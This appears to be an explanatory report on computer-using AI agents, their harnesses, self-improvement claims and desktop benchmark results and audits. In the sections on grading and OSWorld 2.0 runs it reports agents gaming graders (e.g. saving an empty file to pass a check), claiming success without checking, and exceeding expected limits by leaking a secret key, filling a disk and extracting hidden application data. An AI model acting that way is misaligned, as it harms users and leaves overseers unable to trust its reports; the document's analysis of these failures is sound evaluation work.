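# Autonomous Computer-Using Agents: What They Can Do and How Claims of Self-Improvement Are Tested

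## Computer-using agents and what it means for one to improve itself

A computer-using agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a computer, using the screen, mouse and keyboard, typed commands, or both. A person might ask one to fill in an online form, clean up a spreadsheet or fix a program, and it works in the same applications, files and websites that an office worker would use. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists several current examples, including Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

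Some developers and researchers report that their agents improve themselves by keeping notes on past mistakes, rewriting the software that runs them, or helping to train models. A self-improvement claim is a claim that changes an agent made to itself, or to a model, caused better performance. Causation is hard to establish because an agent's score can rise for other reasons.

### The agent loop

A model by itself takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot press a button, so a program has to act as an intermediary between the model and the computer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* explains the exchange step by step, using the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop.

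1. The developer's program sends the model the request and a list of actions it may ask for. Anthropic's list has 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, typing text and scrolling.
2. The model replies with one or more actions. For the cat picture it might ask for a click on the browser icon, giving the position in pixels, and then for a new screenshot.
3. The program performs the actions in order and returns a result for each: an image for a screenshot, a short line of text for a click. If one action fails, the program skips the rest of the batch and reports the failure.
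4. The model reads the results. Either it asks for further actions, which sends the process back to step 3, or it answers in plain text, which ends the loop.

Anthropic's sample code also stops after ten rounds unless the developer sets another limit, so that a stuck agent cannot run up costs indefinitely.

The loop normally ends when the model stops asking for actions, but this doesn't prove that it did the task. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the computer at the end). An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A test therefore needs a grader, which is a program, model or person that decides whether the agent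 did the task. In this example, a good grader would check the database for the reservation.

Agents that type commands run the same loop with different feedback. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that a screenshot carries much visual detail that the model must interpret, while a command usually returns text and a code that signals success or failure. Mistakes can be more serious with typed commands, however, because they tend to have larger effects and are harder to undo. Many setups combine both approaches. Anthropic's own example gives the model a command line and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard.

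### Full access and an unsupervised loop

An agent that runs on someone's everyday computer often inherits that person's privileges. According to Huang and colleagues, these can include access to saved browser logins, keys to servers and online services, private documents, and company code. They also compared this access with what the work requires. On tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks for testing agents, the machine exposed more than 100,000 files, but both agents and people touched orders of magnitude fewer.

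Developers can require a person to approve some of an agent's actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing in which coding agents may freely read logs and edit files in the user's own project, but need a person's approval before they submit a job or write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The second rule is relevant to self-improvement because it exists partly to stop an agent from changing its own permissions by editing its configuration without approval. The developers call action without any confirmation "autopilot" and have not switched any kind of action to that setting.

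When nobody has to approve its steps, an agent can keep working until its budget runs out. It can retry a failed approach, install a missing program, or spend an hour building on an early mistake. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its programming agent, show the longest stretches of work growing. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The figures come from interactive sessions, where a user is at least nominally present, so they exclude agents that work overnight.

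Some agents also start work unprompted. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent begins choosing its own tasks once the user has been away for 30 minutes. Its policy allows inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, but forbids payments and publication. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and unrestricted command lines. Software activated each agent every half hour to go through a checklist, and the agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. In practice, people initiated most actions. The scheduler often failed, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even after an owner had told them to act alone. A report that an agent worked autonomously should therefore include a count of human interventions.

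### Model and harness

Each agent described so far has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The harness is the software around it: the instructions, the list of tools, the memory, and the code that runs the loop and controls what input the model gets at each step. Many authors call this the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some use the two words for different layers, with the scaffold as the instructions and tool descriptions and the harness as the code that executes the loop. It also explains that a harness matters so much because a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers once and stops.

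The harness can greatly change an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score rewards finishing levels in few moves compared with humans. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same weights, scores 38.3 on the public games in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses that people refined. Some of that gap may reflect tuning to these particular games, since the developers of at least one refined system used the full public set to choose among versions. An agent's score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out, so a higher score after someone swaps the harness is not evidence of a better model.

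### Four things an agent can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as weights and a scaffold, and use the term "self-improvement" only for lasting changes to either, which excludes working memory that disappears at the end of a task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) further divides the scaffold into assets, such as memory and skills, and the architecture that uses them. Including the possibility of building a new model, an agent has four targets for self-improvement: its weights, its assets, its architecture and a new model.

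The lightest is its notes and skills. A skill is a written procedure or piece of code that the agent stores and reuses on later tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, quote a skill that began with an instruction to create a summary file when the task required it. After several rounds of practice, the automatic editing process had changed this to an instruction to create a summary file for every task.

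An agent can also rewrite its harness code. In one of Lehmann and Vahdati's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of its own games and found that it was hitting limits on decisions and using its memory poorly. It then reprogrammed how its harness rationed moves, stored notes and presented the game, while the model's weights stayed the same.

Changing the weights requires a training run. For example, an agent might attempt thousands of programming problems, keep the solutions that pass automatic tests, and feed them to a training procedure that makes such solutions more likely. Undoing a bad training run is much harder than deleting a bad note. Ren and colleagues describe training as slower and more expensive than editing the scaffold, but with effects that are more stable and spread across more tasks.

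Finally, an agent can help build a successor, for instance by writing the training code for the next model or running the experiments that decide its design. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. That figure measures a share of labour, not how much better the next model became because Claude did the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained cycle of improvement.

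### Gains that last and gains that compound

An agent that edits spreadsheets can improve in three ways. It can notice an error in a formula it wrote and correct it, which improves that spreadsheet, but it may make the same mistake tomorrow. If it instead saves a short check, and the next twenty spreadsheets come out right the first time, it has kept a gain. It can also change the way it learns from errors, perhaps by testing each new check on old spreadsheets before saving it, so that its later lessons become more useful. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinctions between local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development.

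Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey on robots, write the difference as two update rules. Let x stand for what the system has learned, D for its recent experience, and φ for the procedure that turns experience into changes:

xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

In ordinary learning, only the first line applies, and φ stays as its designers made it. Recursion begins when the system also revises φ and then uses the revised version in the next round. Han and colleagues grade the evidence for this from L0 to L3. L0 is a change that vanishes at the end of a task, L1 is a gain that lasts, and L2 is a revised procedure that later learning uses. L3 requires proof that the revised procedure improves the system more than the old one did. The step from L2 to L3 matters because a system can revise its learning procedure and make it worse.

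*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea behind L3 to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later defined recursive self-improvement as growth in the capacity to improve. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A system must help build a next version that is itself better at making improvements, and this must continue from one version to the next. Each new version must either need less work for an improvement of similar size or make a larger one with the same resources. Faster progress is not enough, because running more workers in parallel can speed up progress even while each improvement becomes harder to find. Very little research attempts to meet this standard. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey improve a system against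 a fixed, external measure, with people still auditing the results.

### What a self-improvement claim has to show

Even the modest claim, that an agent kept a gain for later tasks, takes some care to support. Six conditions matter most.

- A score before the change and a score after it, with the same grader and the same underlying model, unless the model is the thing that changed.
- Held-out tasks, which played no part in making or choosing the improvement. The summary-file rule shows why. Piao and colleagues report that this edit raised the success rate on practice tasks by 5 percentage points and lowered it by 5 on new ones.
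- Equal time and money. Both versions need the same allowance of steps, attempts and spending on each task, and the cost of producing the improvement belongs in the report as well.
- Repeated runs. Agents are inconsistent: one that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.
- A frozen control, meaning an unchanged copy that goes through the same evaluation. The movement in its scores is evaluation noise, the variation that appears when nothing about the agent has changed.
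- A change that the agent made. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that when an engineer studies the failures and redesigns the harness, what has improved is the engineer's understanding.

As a hypothetical example of the size of the gains involved, an agent might complete 50 of 100 tasks, revise its notes overnight, and complete 56 when it retakes the test.

The agent may just have been lucky. If it has an even chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, independently of the others, its second run will beat its first by 6 points or more about 22% of the time, even if the agent has not changed. If it instead always solves 40 tasks, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, its average is still 50, but a jump that large happens by luck only about 4% of the time. Two scores are not enough to tell which kind of agent this is, but several runs of the frozen control would be.

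Reporting only the best of several scores makes luck look like progress. Suppose the agent wrote five versions of its notes, tried each on the test, and reported the best score. In the coin-flip case, the top score would average about 56 even if all five versions were identical. Held-out tasks must therefore play no part in making or choosing the improvement.

Other routes to 56 involve no chance at all:

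- The notes may contain answers or file names from these 100 tasks, which will be useless on the next hundred.
- The second run may have allowed a retry. If a second attempt rescues 12% of the 50 failures, that alone adds 6 points.
- A website that six tasks depend on may have been down the first evening and working the next.
- The model's provider may have replaced it with a newer version under the same name.
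- An engineer may have fixed a broken tool in the morning.
- The agent may have found a grader shortcut, a way to raise the score without doing the task better, such as saving an empty file under the name that the grader looks for.

The result would be stronger if, on 100 new tasks with equal budgets, the frozen copy scored 49, 51, 50, 52 and 48 in five runs and the copy with the revised notes scored 56, 55, 58, 56 and 55. If nobody had interfered with either copy and an inspection of the completed tasks found no shortcuts, the notes would be the best explanation of the difference.

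That would still be a kept gain, but not a recursive one. To test for recursion, the experimenter would have to compare the old and new ways of improving. Han and colleagues would apply each to the same starting learner with the same resources, then measure on independent tests which one produced the larger further gain. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a related comparison, a fixed-improver control, in which the improvement procedure keeps its original form while the rest of the system improves. If the full system does no better than that control, the experiment provides no evidence that rewriting the procedure helped.

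## What desktop benchmarks show agents can complete

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a grader, that different agents can attempt. The best-known one for computer-using agents is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, first released in April 2024. It contains 369 short tasks in ordinary desktop software such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome. The agent works on a real operating system, and once it stops, a program checks whether the machine has reached the right state. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the steps in between don't affect the grade. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the application lacks the requested feature, and the correct response is to report that the task can't be done.

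When OSWorld appeared, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark in July 2025, after collecting about 300 reported problems, and its checked results now appear as OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of those results, shows that scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.1% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. A more elaborate system that can also act by running code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, had scored 90.2% a week earlier.

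Most of these scores come from a single run, and the conditions vary. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% when allowed 15 steps and 62.9% when allowed 100. Agent S3, a harness from Simular, scored 62.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5 when it made one attempt per task and 69.9% when it made ten and picked one. The 72% score for people was measured before the tasks were repaired, so an agent's score of 86% on the repaired tasks doesn't establish that it outperforms people by 14 points.

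*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checks intermediate steps as well as the final result. It breaks more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, and AI models judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score may partly reflect tasks it completed correctly in ways nobody had planned for, so the gap is weak evidence that 83.4% is too high. The subgoals are more useful for diagnosing failures, because they distinguish an agent that clicks in the wrong place from one that drifts into irrelevant actions.

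### The design of OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 the leading agents had similar scores near the top of OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) replaces these with 108 much longer workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and roughly 70% take more than an hour. The workflows use desktop applications and 31 websites, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and a visa portal. The researchers host the websites themselves so that they can set the contents before a run and inspect them afterwards.

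In one task, the user gives the agent a short request to submit a reimbursement claim for a work trip. The company's policy document is open on the screen, and the agent has to find the right account codes in it. Receipts and e-tickets are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and the employee's details appear only in an old expense report. While the agent fills in the form, a new email can arrive that changes what the user may claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

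Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulates the user so that last step can be tested without a person available. It answers only from a limited set of facts about the task, and an agent that never asks for them has to guess.

Mid-task messages and questions to the user are the most novel parts of the design, but few tasks involve them. Events change the task midway in 10 of the 108 tasks, and the researchers tagged 6 as requiring the agent to ask the user a question. Far more tasks require the agent to combine several sources (46), infer something unstated (43) or keep track of many items at once (43). The overall score therefore measures long, careful office work much more than the ability to handle interruptions.

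Tasks have an average of about 27 checks. The grader applies them to the final state of the machine, in any order, so an agent can earn full marks by different routes. Programs perform most of the checks. When a program can't judge something, such as whether an email suits its context, a model answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and these answers contribute 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed every task to confirm it was solvable.

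The researchers describe the tasks as professional workflows, but a small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them. The annotators learned the software from tutorials and drew on online discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. Most of the tasks are therefore outsiders' plausible reconstructions of professional work, and they may miss what an accountant or engineer would find hard.

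### The first results

Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest reasoning setting and allowed to send several actions at once, did best. Its strict completion rate was 20.6%, meaning it passed every check on about 22 tasks, and its partial score was 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5% on the same measures. MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6, two of the cheaper models in the test, each had a strict completion rate of 4.6%.

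Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. Dividing by the share of tasks completed gives roughly $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5, excluding the cost of checking which tasks were completed.

Allowing more than 300 steps barely raised completion rates. Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the benchmark, reports scores at three step budgets on its *OSWorld 2.0* results page. Claude Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, completed 4.6% of tasks with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. The increase from 300 to 500 steps raised its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1% but added only one completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at all three budgets.

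Longer tasks were much harder. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model tested completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Short tasks were often hard too. The models did well on only 11% of tasks that a person finishes in under half an hour, and badly on 44%. Some of these short tasks require the agent to see and react quickly, which people do without effort. Human working time is therefore a weaker guide to difficulty here than Yuan and colleagues take it to be in software engineering.

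### Where the agents went wrong

The agents could mostly click, type and write code well enough, but had trouble keeping track of the whole task. In one workflow, the agent must record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while colleagues send messages that first override a rule and then change the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the visible application and kept the row intact, but missed one approval.

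Several agents guessed in situations where a person would have asked the user. In an application for a US exchange visa, agents in the weaker runs submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Agents also failed to check their finished work. When asked to rebuild a bracket from an engineering drawing, they produced parts that looked right but had the wrong geometry. Every model the researchers examined spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

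The agent loop itself causes a different kind of failure. On a hotel booking site, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button in its screenshot and correctly decides to click it, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

In the same runs, agents also caused side effects that a user would mind. One published a code repository containing a secret access key. Another had 398 MB of disk space left and filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio. Across 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Bypassing the interface can be a sensible way to save time, but some of the bypasses came after an obstacle where a careful assistant would have stopped to ask.

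Newer models may behave better in this respect. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test built from computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, where lower is better, against 22.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The tasks also differ from those in OSWorld 2.0, so the test can't show how often Astra would leak a key or fill a disk there.

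### What 25 checks out of 27 are worth

Suppose an agent files the expense claim and passes 25 of 27 checks. If the checks count equally, its partial score is 25/27, or 92.6%. Under strict completion, the task counts as a failure, and the agent gets no credit for the checks it passed.

Two agents can have the same partial score across the whole benchmark but very different strict completion rates. An agent that passed 25 of 27 checks on every one of the 108 tasks would have a partial score of 92.6% and strict completion of zero. Most people would much prefer an agent that finished 100 tasks perfectly and did nothing on the other eight. Its partial score would also be 92.6%, but so would its strict completion (100/108).

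Strict completion is demanding because failing any one of many checks fails the whole task. If an agent passed each of 27 checks 92.6% of the time, independently, it would finish only one task in eight. To finish half its tasks, it would need to pass each check about 97.5% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, since one wrong employee number can cause several to fail. If they were, an agent with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% would finish almost no tasks, but Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of them. Its passes were concentrated in some tasks, and on the tasks it didn't finish, it passed about 43% of the checks on average.

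Neither measure shows whether the result is useful, because the two missing checks might concern a file name or the amount of the claim. Public trackers use different measures. Epoch AI charts strict completion, while Steel.dev, whose leaderboard records who ran each test and how, ranks by partial score because it separates the systems better. The choice can reverse a ranking. Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score (73.0%, in a run by Simular) than Claude Opus 5 (68.3%, in a run by Snorkel AI), but Opus 5 leads on strict completion, with 31.4% to Sai's 28.3%. Anyone who claims that an agent has improved itself should therefore give both numbers.

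### Scores since June 2026

Scores have risen quickly since the first results, but the test has also changed. The first release is dated 24 June 2026. A second release on 8 August changed the tasks and grading, and Anthropic's latest figures use a version called OSWorld 2.1. Some companies test only on an offline subset of tasks that work without internet access. The table gives selected results, with strict completion where the company or tracker published it.

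| Model or agent | Who ran the test | Release and tasks | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yuan and colleagues | 24 June, all 108 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 24 June, all 108 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | Release not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, via Steel.dev | 8 August | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, via Steel.dev | 8 August, offline subset | – | 69.2% |
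| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8 August, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, via Steel.dev | 8 August, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | 55% | 89.3% |

The partial score for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The strict score comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which summarises Anthropic's technical report on the model and gives 53% for the best earlier Claude model. On these numbers, Fable 5.2 passes about three-quarters of the checks on the tasks it leaves unfinished, so it typically misses six or seven checks out of 27 on those tasks.

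Some of the rise in scores since June comes from changes in test conditions. Two models were tested under more than one set of conditions, and both scored higher on OSWorld 2.1. GPT-6 Astra went from 72.6% in OpenAI's run to 79.5% in Anthropic's table, and Fable 5.1 went from 77.9% to 83.5%. The release, the subset and the settings may all have contributed. But these differences of 6 or 7 points are much smaller than the 34-point gap between Opus 4.8 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so most of the gain in partial score probably reflects better agents. The published strict scores can't be checked this way.

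A single model can have several scores. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same maximum effort, with strict completion rates of 44.3% and 31.4%, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower figure as Snorkel's own independent run. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6% for the same model, averaged over five runs, while Snorkel's two rows show 68.3% and 77.7%. The 13-point gap between Snorkel's two strict scores for Opus 5 is larger than the gap between the lower one and Opus 4.8's strict score in June.

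Companies also differ in which run they publish. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting. Both practices raise the published scores. OpenAI's table for the August offline subset comes closest to a fair comparison between rivals, with partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's researchers produced the Opus 5 score under the official settings.

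Steel.dev's leaderboard has no OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026. OpenAI has promoted the model's results on a different benchmark.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional assignments whose results a grader can verify. It is broader than OSWorld 2.0. Agents may use typed commands, code and web services as well as the screen, and Yuan and colleagues note that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. A high score therefore reflects general skill at computer work more than skill at operating graphical software.

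OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, and 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that the scores include partial credit and that the two companies' models were tested under slightly different conditions. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. This probably happened because Anthropic's safeguards redirect many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. Fable also ran at its maximum effort setting, while Astra ran at "xhigh".

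The lead nearly disappears when scores count only fully completed tasks. Snorkel AI's list for version 1.1 of the benchmark shows GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%. With 122 tasks, the gap between the first two is less than one task. The difference in cost is much larger than any difference in ability these scores can support.

All three models fail more than half of the assignments. Results on OSWorld 2.1 are similar, although the tasks and tools are different.

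### The harness and repeated tries on macOS

The comparisons so far do not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. MacAgentBench, a set of 676 macOS tasks, shows the harness's effect more clearly. The same model completed 73.7% of the tasks in one harness and 39.2% when it could only control the screen. But the advantage disappeared on tasks for which nobody had written a skill beforehand. The extra 34.5 points therefore seem to depend on instructions that people had prepared for particular kinds of task, and a buyer with other kinds of work should expect a completion rate closer to 39.2%.

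OSWorld-Verified shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% using only the screen and 81.5% inside an agent from the company Pointer that could also act through code. The macOS result is more instructive for claims of self-improvement. An agent that wrote its own skills might improve greatly on the tasks they covered and not at all on others, so anyone reporting a test of the improvement must specify which kind of task it used.

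MacAgentBench also has figures for repeated tries. Its best setup solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries, and 58.6% all four times. It helps to compare this with an agent that has a 73.7% chance on every task and every try, independently:

- The chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.263⁴, or 99.5%.
- The chance of four successes would be 0.737⁴, or 29.5%.

The real agent is much better at solving the same task repeatedly, but much further from solving every task at least once. It solved 58.6% of tasks on every try, 26.6% on some tries, and 14.8% on none.

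Retrying therefore has limits for the user. About one task in seven failed on all four tries, whereas independent tries at the average score would have left almost none unsolved. Even reaching 85.2% requires someone to tell which of the four attempts worked. However, a success on one try predicts success on the others better than the average score implies. If 73.7% is also the average over these four tries, about 80% of the tasks solved on any one try were solved on all four, compared with 40% if the tries were independent.

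This pattern also affects before-and-after tests. In the earlier example of an agent that completes 50 of 100 tasks, luck alone produced a 6-point jump far less often when most tasks were sure successes or sure failures. The macOS agent is closer to that case, so its total score should vary less from run to run than if every task were a coin flip. However, four tries are too few to prove that an agent always solves a task, and some of the 58.6% of tasks it solved all four times would probably fail on a fifth try.

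### Largely solved or far from solved

People who consider computer use largely solved can cite OSWorld-Verified, where agents' success rate has risen from 12% to between 86% and 90% in a little over two years. People originally completed 72% of the tasks. Some of the tasks agents still fail may be faulty, so there is little room left to improve. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to take over tedious jobs like filling in forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. The benchmark supports that description for work of this length and kind, at least when the software resembles what the benchmark covers.

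Yuan and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that agents were "still far from professional-level computer use". The best agent in their tests scored 20.6%, but that figure is now out of date, since five months later the leading model completes about 55% of a revised version of the test. Their diagnosis may still hold, because the newest models leave nearly half of the long tasks unfinished, but nobody has published an equally detailed study of how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra fails. It is also unclear whether agents still fail all workflows of nearly three hours.

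Much of the disagreement is about which tasks should count and how much credit a nearly completed task deserves. A draft that passes three-quarters of its checks can save time for someone who was going to review it anyway, but it is much less useful to someone who wanted to hand over the whole job. If Fable 5.2 did as well in an office as on OSWorld 2.1, it would finish about 55 of every 100 similar workflows, and a person would still have to check which ones it had finished.

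## Audits of how benchmarks score agents

To produce a benchmark score, someone writes a task, an agent attempts it, software records the attempt, a grader judges it, and a leaderboard publishes the average result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong in this process. The task may be outdated or impossible, and the record may lack the evidence a reviewer needs. The grader may reject a valid answer or accept a bad one, and the published report may omit the settings used to produce the score.

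### The repair of OSWorld

According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking their tasks in four rounds before the first release. More than 300 problems were still reported over the next fifteen months, and a team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix them.

Many of the faults came from live websites. One task relied on a CSV export that speedtest.net later removed. Other sites blocked agents as robots, and booking tasks expired as their dates passed. The team replaced some sites with equivalents, extended booking windows from four months to eight or more, and flagged the tasks most likely to break again.

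Other tasks could go wrong before the agent did anything. In one, the agent had to copy a screenshot to the position of the cursor. A setup script was supposed to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document by pressing the down key eight times, but this worked only if LibreOffice had finished loading. Its first launch on a new cloud machine could take a minute, so a slow computer could lower an agent's score.

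The graders had faults too. One task was to double-space two paragraphs, but the instructions left it unclear whether the empty line between them should change, so the grader should accept both versions. Another was to join two CSV files, with no instructions for handling the second header row. The developers had also marked some possible tasks as impossible. For example, they hadn't considered that agents could customise the background of the code editor VS Code by installing an extension.

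The team mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. The new graders tolerate small differences in colour, ignore formatting such as dollar signs, and accept several solutions to the same task. Most of these changes make the graders more lenient, so they produce fewer false failures but may pass incorrect work. Much of the feedback came from companies whose agents are scored on OSWorld, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. A developer has more reason to investigate a false failure than a false pass, so the repair probably removed more false failures than false passes.

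Before the repair, many developers had kept their discoveries to themselves. Some altered tasks to raise their scores, according to XLANG Lab. The lab now runs submitted agents itself before it lists a result as verified.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published an audit of runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. They examined 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four benchmarks of web and office tasks, and ran no new agents. For each run, they asked whether the agent had failed, the grader had rejected a valid result, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell.

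Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. The final labels for these 104 runs came from the human judgments, with a majority vote where the two groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the labels the models had agreed on.

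| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures audited | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop software | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
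| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong: 10.7% because of grader errors and 4.7% because of broken tasks. In one WebArena run, the grader marked the agent as failing even though it had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a robot check from another. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

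The OSWorld runs come from the repaired version, so two months of work by ten people had not eliminated the problem. But with only 57 runs, OSWorld's true rate of wrong failure verdicts could plausibly be from 10% to 29%. WorkArena's result is also uncertain, since 24 runs without an error are compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Its graders check particular fields in a business database, so valid answers are probably less likely to take an unexpected form.

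Across all five benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong verdicts is 10.4% to 22.0%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement among the judges. On the 104 runs that every judge reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other group judged 20.2% wrong. These runs include all the hard cases, so agreement on ordinary ones should be better. Still, the audit is stronger evidence that errors are common than that the error rate is 15%.

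The judges found fewer scoring mistakes without screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A benchmark that releases only text logs could therefore seem more reliable than it is, because reviewers would miss many of its mistakes.

### How the agents failed

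In the other 122 runs, the agents had really failed. The most common cause, in 36 runs, was that the agent kept repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". In another 8 runs the agent stopped too early, and in 4 it checked its work badly or not at all.

Planning problems caused 43 failures. In 20 of these the agent kept returning to a plan that didn't work, in 18 it broke the instructions, and in 5 it relied on a feature that didn't exist. In another 17 failures, the agent had a reasonable plan but carried it out badly, for example by clicking the wrong button. The remaining 14 were ambiguous or fit none of the categories.

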